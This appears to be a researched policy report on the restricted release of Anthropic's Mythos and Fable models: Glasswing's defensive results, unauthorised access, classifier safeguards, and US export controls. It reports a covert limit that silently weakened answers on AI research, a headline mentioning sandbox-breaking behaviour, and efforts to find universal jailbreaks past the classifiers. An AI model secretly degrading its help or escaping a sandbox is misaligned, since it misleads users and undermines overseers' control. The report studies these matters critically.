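Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Recognising a known flaw may also be much easier than discovering it. But it is plausible, as Epoch AI suggests, that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview helped defenders mainly by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, which saves staff from investigating imaginary ones, but it is also most of what an attacker needs.

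### The head-start argument

Anthropic said that Glasswing would give defenders "a head start", the kind of lead that Commey's model describes. The argument is that other companies will soon build similar models, and some may release them without adequate safeguards. Once users have installed a repair for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw, however good their model is. Software makers who get the model first can remove many flaws before attackers start looking for them. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started exploiting flaws while defenders were still testing repairs and persuading millions of people to install them.

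Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 serious flaws that a model like Mythos Preview can find. The model finds all of them in the first month, and the company can repair 25 a week. If attackers get a similar model after 26 weeks, the company will have repaired 650 flaws, leaving 350 for them to find. If they get one after four weeks, 900 flaws will remain. The company needs 40 weeks to repair everything, so a one-year lead is enough and an 18-month lead adds nothing. Finding flaws twice as fast would not change these numbers, but repairing 50 a week would let the company finish in 20 weeks.

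Glasswing soon ran into this limit. Within weeks its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them, and that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

The illustration assumes that the company adds no new flaws and that the model can find only a fixed number. AISI's results cast doubt on the second assumption, because Mythos Preview kept improving up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's inference that defenders would have to use more tokens looking for exploits than attackers do. At Anthropic's prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix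 of input and output. Apple can afford thousands of such attempts, unlike the volunteers who maintain a small open-source program. If Breunig is right, defenders will have to keep paying after their head start ends, because attackers will keep searching.

### How soon competitors caught up

In April Graham told Axios that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. In June Anthropic narrowed the estimate to six to 12 months for "many other AI companies".

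OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which covered AISI's results in May, reported that GPT-5.5 completed the test in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that both models averaged about 22 steps.

But AISI had first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that Anthropic's partners used completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which measures the share of an attacker's goals that a model achieves by writing exploits for real flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, according to figures that the economist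 Thomas Mosk collected from US government tests and OpenAI. Many older tests had become too easy to show this difference.

Graham's forecast was therefore too long for attacks on simple networks. For difficult exploits, nothing had contradicted it as of July, when US government testers published their comparison. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* suggests why such forecasts are hard to make. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

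Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's public release had not led to a cyber catastrophe. OpenAI had restricted high-risk requests in the public version and given a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals, so this suggests that a company can sell a strong hacking model if it adds safeguards. It is weaker evidence about releasing Mythos Preview without such safeguards, because GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits.

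Attackers who want to avoid a provider's safeguards need open weights. The best Chinese open model in Mosk's comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench. AISI found that leading Chinese models performed as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead of the trend, open models would reach its level roughly 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. Both figures are uncertain, so this estimate is rough, but it falls within the period Anthropic forecast in June.

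### What the partners did with the time

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a November working paper, examines whether Glasswing companies found and repaired more software flaws. It uses public records of flaws, which usually appear once a repair is ready. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. None of the Chinese firms could join because Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models since September 2025.

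For each firm and month between October 2025 and September 2026, Mosk calculated log(1 + N), where N is the number of flaws publicly disclosed in the firm's products. After the Glasswing firms got access, this figure rose by 0.784 more for them than for the Chinese firms over the same months. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%. A typical Glasswing firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month before getting access and disclosed about 36 more a month afterward. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

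Flaws that require an understanding of what the program should do, such as missing checks on a user's permissions, rose about as much as those that a computer can confirm by making a program crash. The average firm's own staff went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32. The median time between reserving an entry in the public register and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not just clearing a backlog. They also fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

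Most of the Chinese firms disclosed few flaws, and log(1 + N) understates growth from very small numbers. A firm that goes from one flaw to two doubles its disclosures, but 1 + N rises only from two to three. Some of the apparent effect could therefore have come from the Chinese firms' small counts. Mosk also used a method without this problem and found a larger effect, roughly a tripling. He found no effect when he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier.

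The choice of comparison firms matters more. When Mosk used 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was about 40% and, by his standard test, only weakly significant. This comparison stops in May because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The shorter period may explain part of the difference, since the increase over Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. But the 26 firms could also buy other American models, which the Chinese firms could not. Mosk found that Opus 4.6, released in February, did not explain his main result. The effect of tools that arrived soon after Mythos Preview, such as GPT-5.5, is harder to separate. The 120% figure probably includes some of it, so the 40% figure is a better guide to what Mythos Preview itself added in the first two months.

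Joining Glasswing also gave a company free credits and a reason to put more staff on security, so Mosk's result is evidence about the whole programme more than about the model's ability. Epoch AI had raised this problem in June, after counting a sharp rise in serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them.

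#### Outside researchers

Large software companies pay independent researchers for each flaw they report, and about 7,200 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. None of them got access to Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that, after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Researchers did not leave the field, so some of the benefit of Glasswing may have reached companies without access because skilled people moved to their software.

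The decline was small for each researcher. Even those who had done most of their work on Glasswing code reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have started before the launch. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms still roughly tripled overall, mostly from people who had received no credit in 2024.

#### Attackers

Publishing a flaw can help attackers because many users are slow to install fixes. Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The fall was mainly in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the company disclosed them.

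But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Suppose 13 firms disclose 380 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 6.5 of them within three months, roughly the average before the launch. The share is 1.7%. If the firms disclose another 380 flaws that no attacker uses, the share halves, but the firms suffer just as many attacks. Mosk also calls the fall in the share only "suggestive", because with 13 Glasswing firms his method may make the estimate look more precise than it is. His data rule out a doubling of attacks on the firms but not a moderate increase or decrease.

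If the head-start argument is right, attacks will fall later, once attackers have similar models but companies have already repaired the flaws. Six months is too short to test that, because many of the exploits attackers used in that time probably date from before April. Mosk also can't tell whether users installed the repairs, or how many flaws the companies had found but not yet disclosed. Across the 13 firms, the extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners reported finding in their first weeks. Most of those flaws had not been disclosed by late May.

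Anthropic chose large companies with skilled security teams, so smaller organisations might have gained much less from the same model. The Chinese firms were smaller and worked under stricter disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. His paper is good evidence that the companies used their early access, but it does not yet show that people's computers are safer.

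### Scarce computing capacity and publicity

Limited computing capacity might explain why Anthropic gave few users access to Mythos Preview, but not why it restricted them to cybersecurity work or gave away up to $100 million in credits. The model was expensive, and Anthropic reported that its own staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, which also took up capacity. But if Anthropic had only wanted to ration computing power, it could have raised the price and sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose.

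Two months later Anthropic released a public model, Claude Fable 5. ForkLog reported that it had the same underlying design as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but kept safety restrictions that Mythos 5 lacked. The concern about hacking explains this difference better than a shortage of computing power, since the two models would presumably cost about the same to run. But Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 after two weeks, so capacity may have been tight. Limited capacity could have influenced the timing and the number of partners in April, but the size of its effect can't be determined without Anthropic's internal records.

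The restriction also brought Anthropic publicity. Withholding a model as too dangerous to sell advertises its power to investors, who expect the company to build the most capable AI. A draft blog post about Mythos leaked in the weeks before the launch because of a mistake in the company's publishing system. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of coming models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) notes that the June expansion came a day after Anthropic disclosed that it had filed for a possible stock market listing. A recent funding round had valued the company at nearly $1 trillion.

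People had made the same accusation about GPT-2 in 2019, but outsiders had much better evidence this time. AISI's tests, the ExploitBench scores and Epoch AI's analysis all support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits. Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to find flaws are less well supported, as curl's experience shows. Anthropic did not invent the danger it described, though it may well have welcomed the publicity, which may have affected how it presented the model.

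### Unauthorised users

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and documents it had seen. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) states that the group reportedly guessed the model's online location. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they got in through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems.

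As far as anyone has reported, the group did not get the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which Meta could not do after its first LLaMA model leaked. But restricting hosted access works only if the host notices who is using the model, and according to Bloomberg, the group kept using it for two weeks. A state-backed group would have had more skill and more reason to stay hidden, and two weeks may be enough to find and save many exploits.

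Each new partner also brings its own staff and suppliers, so broader access makes a restriction harder to enforce even when each partner is careful. If every organisation independently had a 1% chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one breach would be about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. These figures are only an illustration, and Anthropic required the organisations it added in June to meet security standards before they got access.

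Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in its headline that the group had got Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American government networks and infrastructure. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but the agency still lacked access when the restriction failed to keep out some people without permission.

### Who was left out

All the launch partners were headquartered in the United States. In June, Anthropic expanded the project to countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. None of the 14 countries the report named is in Africa or Latin America. Small companies mostly had to wait for fixes from their suppliers. Maintainers of open-source software could apply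 for access through a separate programme, but independent researchers who search other people's software had no comparable way to get access to the model.

Anthropic acknowledged in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand that would probably need the tools.

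Starting with the largest suppliers makes sense because when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries without access to the model. A few dozen companies can therefore protect far more people than they employ. These updates do not help an organisation that writes its own software, or a company such as Huawei whose products compete with those of the chosen firms.

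Early access also gave the partners a commercial advantage. JPMorganChase could examine its systems with a better model than other banks had, except for any banks among the organisations Anthropic did not name. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Mosk's comparison group includes nine other security companies that were not members at the launch. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must consider more than profit, but it was still a private company deciding which firms in an industry got a powerful tool first.

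Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control because it allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. Governments usually impose such controls, and companies and voters can challenge them through courts or elections. Here the main restriction on access came from Anthropic's terms of service, which had excluded Chinese and Russian companies before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic did not present Glasswing as politically neutral, arguing that the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It had also discussed the model with American officials.

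Anthropic can answer that it would have been reckless to give the model to companies influenced by governments that sponsor cyberattacks, since China requires firms to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. That is a strong reason to exclude those companies, but not to make independent researchers in Kenya or Brazil wait. Such researchers are harder to vet than Microsoft, and admitting thousands of them would increase the risk of a leak. An outside body could weigh those risks without a commercial interest in the decision. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation with members from companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work.

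On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, and moved Glasswing's members into a level called Specialized Access. On the scale of release described earlier, this is a step from chosen partners to trusted access. Researchers no longer need to work for a company that Anthropic has picked, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and Chinese and Russian companies remain excluded.

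## Claude Fable 5 and the capabilities held back from the public

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and at first only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all users once it could reliably prevent misuse, and it now judged its safeguards strong enough. For either version, Anthropic charged $10 for a million input tokens and $50 for a million output tokens, which was 40% of its price for Mythos Preview.

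Vetted users regain only the abilities they need for their work. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

### What happens to a restricted request

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse and can stop the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). They also cover frontier AI development, which Anthropic first handled differently.

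In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers flagged requests, and the app tells the user which model answered. For companies that build on Fable through the API, Anthropic by default blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, but the customer can arrange for another model to answer instead.

For example, a hospital's programmer could use Fable 5's full ability to rewrite the appointment system. If the programmer then asked for a working exploit to prove to a manager that a flaw was serious, Opus 4.8 would answer instead. A Glasswing member could ask Mythos 5 for the same exploit.

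Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. This average does not show how unevenly the restrictions fall. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 3% of sessions, and the classifiers interrupted all of those but only 1% of the rest, the overall rate would still be about 4%.

In early testing, an external bug bounty on the cyber classifiers ran for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all such methods, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

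### Restricting requests instead of users

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, even for uses unrelated to hacking. With Fable 5 it restricted only particular requests, so the public immediately got most of a frontier model's abilities. The same weights were now available at two levels of the release scale described earlier, hosted access for all and trusted access. Anthropic could also change which requests it restricted by retraining a classifier, without building a new model.

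This arrangement relies more on the safeguards. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get into a restricted system, whereas anyone with a Fable account can try to trick its classifiers. The classifiers also have to judge what a request is for, which is especially hard in biology because drug companies and poisoners may ask for similar help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

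Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI specialist and Mythos 5, planned how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams led by general microbiologists beat all three teams led by plant-disease specialists. This suggests the model can make up for missing expertise, though six teams are too few to show by how much. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

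In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then help people interpret laboratory results or study for a biology course, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier before releasing Fable 5 would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all users, not only biologists.

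### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

US government restrictions interrupted access to both models soon after their launch, but Anthropic kept the pairing for later versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, announced that the public model could now search for software flaws but not write exploits for them. The model still redirected requests for penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system to check its defences. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often for users of Claude Code, its programming tool.

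Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards were as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't establish that, because blocks fall both when a classifier becomes more accurate and when it lets more dangerous requests through. Outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous requests got past the safeguards.

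The safeguards sometimes reduce performance on ordinary work too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the apps still send most flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although the company now recommends the newer Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks. An ordinary user with a legitimate security question may therefore get an answer from a model well behind the frontier.

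At first only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two ways for vetted users to get the newer version: the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Large customers that haven't joined the cyber programme can still use Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan their code for flaws and track repairs. This resembles Seger and colleagues' proposal for the drug-discovery tool, because the customer gets the results while Anthropic controls how the model produces them.

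### What researchers need after approval

A scientist approved by an AI company may still be unable to start work. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give researchers AI models or computing power. OpenAI or Anthropic ran six of them, including the Life Sciences Verification Program, and universities, a university consortium and a public agency ran the others. Lavinda used AI models to classify the terms in two passes, each done without access to the other's results.

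Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for applicants' institutions, but found only three across all the programmes. The terms gave much less detail about what happened after access was granted. Six programmes did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about whether recipients used it or what they achieved. In eight or nine programmes, depending on the pass, the terms did not make clear that a recipient could begin the planned work without further action by their institution. That count includes unclear cases as well as definite obstacles, and the two passes often disagreed about individual programmes on this point.

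After winning access, a professor may need the university to review the provider's contract and security, decide which students may take part, and specify what data they may enter. Someone must also be accountable for the students' use. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between being awarded access and being permitted to use it.

Lavinda encountered this gap after receiving a 25-seat workspace for a research team. University policy required staff to consult the information technology department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public or unrestricted information. An automatic ticket arrived, but there was no substantive answer in 18 days, and the university had still not replied when the paper appeared. This is one participant's account of how an award can stall, and it doesn't show how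 often that happens.

Delays matter more when access expires. The Life Sciences Verification Program grants access for a year, or about six months for high-risk work. If an 18-day wait began after approval, it would use up about 5% of the longer period and 10% of the shorter one. A university that already has a contract with the provider and staff to review AI tools can avoid much of this delay, so equal awards may give a small college less usable time. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific groups, but a count of seats would not show whether researchers were allowed to use them.

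### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5 disclosed a restriction on helping others build frontier AI, including work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train large models. Unlike the other safeguards, it would weaken Fable's answers without notifying the user. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations, and giving it a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in 1,000.

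Anthropic's main stated reason was safety. It feared speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing the ban technically would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

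Even a rare hidden limit can mislead people badly. An engineer comparing two chip designs might abandon the better one because Fable gave weak advice about it, and would have no reason to check with another model. If Fable refused openly, the engineer would know to look elsewhere.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to openly restrict the model's cybersecurity and biology capabilities. He objected that the company was misleading people who asked about AI research, and called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for the other two fields. This inconsistency made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position.

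In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, as saying that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The episode does not prove that argument, but a company needs better evidence to justify a restriction that hinders its competitors than one that hinders only criminals.

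Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 openly and give API customers a reason for each refusal. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

The change fixed the immediate problem. Lambert praised its speed but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Customers still depend on the provider to disclose any other hidden limits, as Anthropic had disclosed this one. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that describing how a company trains a model to behave is not enough, because the company can alter that behaviour when people use the model. It recommends that companies give equally serious guarantees about the model in use.

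### Anthropic's own use of the model

Jeremy Howard, who had written about GPT-2's release in 2019, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier AI research while limiting everyone else. He thought this would let the frontier keep advancing and increase the imbalance of power, and visibility does not answer that objection.

Anthropic kept the limit after making it visible and gave another reason for it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. This reason could justify blocking those adversaries, but Anthropic already barred companies under Chinese control from its models. The classifier screens requests by subject, so it also restricts an American university working on chip design. Anthropic's later pages on versions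 5.1 and 5.2 describe the limits on cybersecurity and biology but don't mention AI development, so the current status of that limit is unclear. Neither of the two verification programmes is for AI developers.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card on the forum LessWrong, calls the secrecy a serious mistake but considers the limit legitimate, even if Anthropic's motive was partly competitive. The best safety defence of the limit relies on Bostrom's argument that a secure lead gives a developer time to make a system safe. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, selling them the same research help would shorten its lead and speed up the whole field. The limit is also narrow, since competitors can still use Fable for most other work.

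This defence assumes that Anthropic is more careful, and that it will use its lead to improve safety rather than to move even faster. Anthropic is judging its own conduct on both points and benefits commercially if customers believe it. The defence also assumes that the limit slows the developers who pose the greatest danger. A large rival can use its own frontier model for research, while a university laboratory or a small company making open models may have no equivalent.

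How much this limit matters depends on how much the model speeds up research. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. A smaller gain could still give the company a growing lead. If Anthropic's model made its research 30% faster, the company would do 15.6 months of work in a year. A rival whose own model gave a 20% gain would do 14.4 months of work and fall 1.2 months behind each year, while a laboratory without such help would do 12 and fall 3.6 months behind. If the gain is close to zero, the limit does little to protect anyone or to give Anthropic an advantage.

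Howard proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the top model would not use it for frontier AI research but everyone else would have access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but this does not follow, because another laboratory could use the top model to build a better one and take the lead. His rule would spread power more evenly, but it would also create the close race that worried Bostrom.

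## The US government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. The department allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI began offering its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had approved. Before June 2026, American AI companies had decided for themselves who could use their restricted models.

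### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and compulsory the order's testing programme should be. The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers would let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them, and would choose those partners with the government.

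The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners before a public release. To spread access, it also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Under Project Glasswing, small organisations like these had mostly had to wait for their suppliers' repairs.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), called the order "light-touch". Another by Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it "voluntary in form" but noted that it set up a government-managed review period. Before the agencies had finished designing the framework, the Commerce Department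 used a compulsory power instead.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It required a licence for any foreign national, anywhere in the world, to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. Researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

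The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule barred, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago but not an American working in Paris.

Business customers made citizenship harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests also come through companies' internal tools, automated agents and other software connected to the API. If 2,000 employees of an American bank use Fable through one internal assistant, Anthropic may see requests from the bank without knowing the citizenship of the person typing. Anthropic said it had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were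 foreign, a check that caught 99% of foreign users would still miss a million.

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that about 200 organisations also kept the older Mythos Preview. As a result, many of the largest defenders still had a strong hacking model, but others did not. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security and technology industries. CEPA, a policy institute, argued that a measure meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders.

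### How export law reached a hosted model

Export controls traditionally govern goods, software and technical information that leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them under a 2018 law. The bureau can send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

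The controls also cover "deemed exports". If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a laboratory in California that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa has exported them to India. Releases to permanent residents of the United States are not deemed exports.

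To apply this to Fable, the department had to treat the model as controlled technology and each use of it as a release of that technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both steps new. The bureau had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

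Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that answering a user's prompt releases the model, because the user never sees the weights, architecture or code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a hosted model one.

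Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software. The government could then restrict exploits without restricting help with a spreadsheet. But the department's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, named the two models rather than any kind of answer. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, to restrict citizens of every foreign country.

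The department thus ignored Shevlane's distinction between using a model and possessing it. Reddie (2026) asks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* whether rules built to control things can govern capabilities at all. If an answer from a hosted model counts as an export, any American company that sells software over the internet could need licences for some of its foreign users.

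Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay and Mayer Brown both discuss the letter's text and are more doubtful about the legal basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later.

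### Approved users for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that he was satisfied with the safeguards for letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies were on the list.

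Fable stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government evidently trusted a list of known users more than it trusted classifiers. That is a reasonable response to a report that someone had bypassed the classifiers, but it ended the broad public access that Fable's classifiers had made possible.

On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. According to Axios, two White House offices had asked the company to limit the launch, the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Axios' source said they did so because Sol had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had judged that Sol fell short of Critical, the highest level of hacking risk in its framework, and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved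 customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers had approval, and The Next Web (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the government was approving them one by one. OpenAI released the models to the public in July.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, almost 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

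### The security case and the companies' objections

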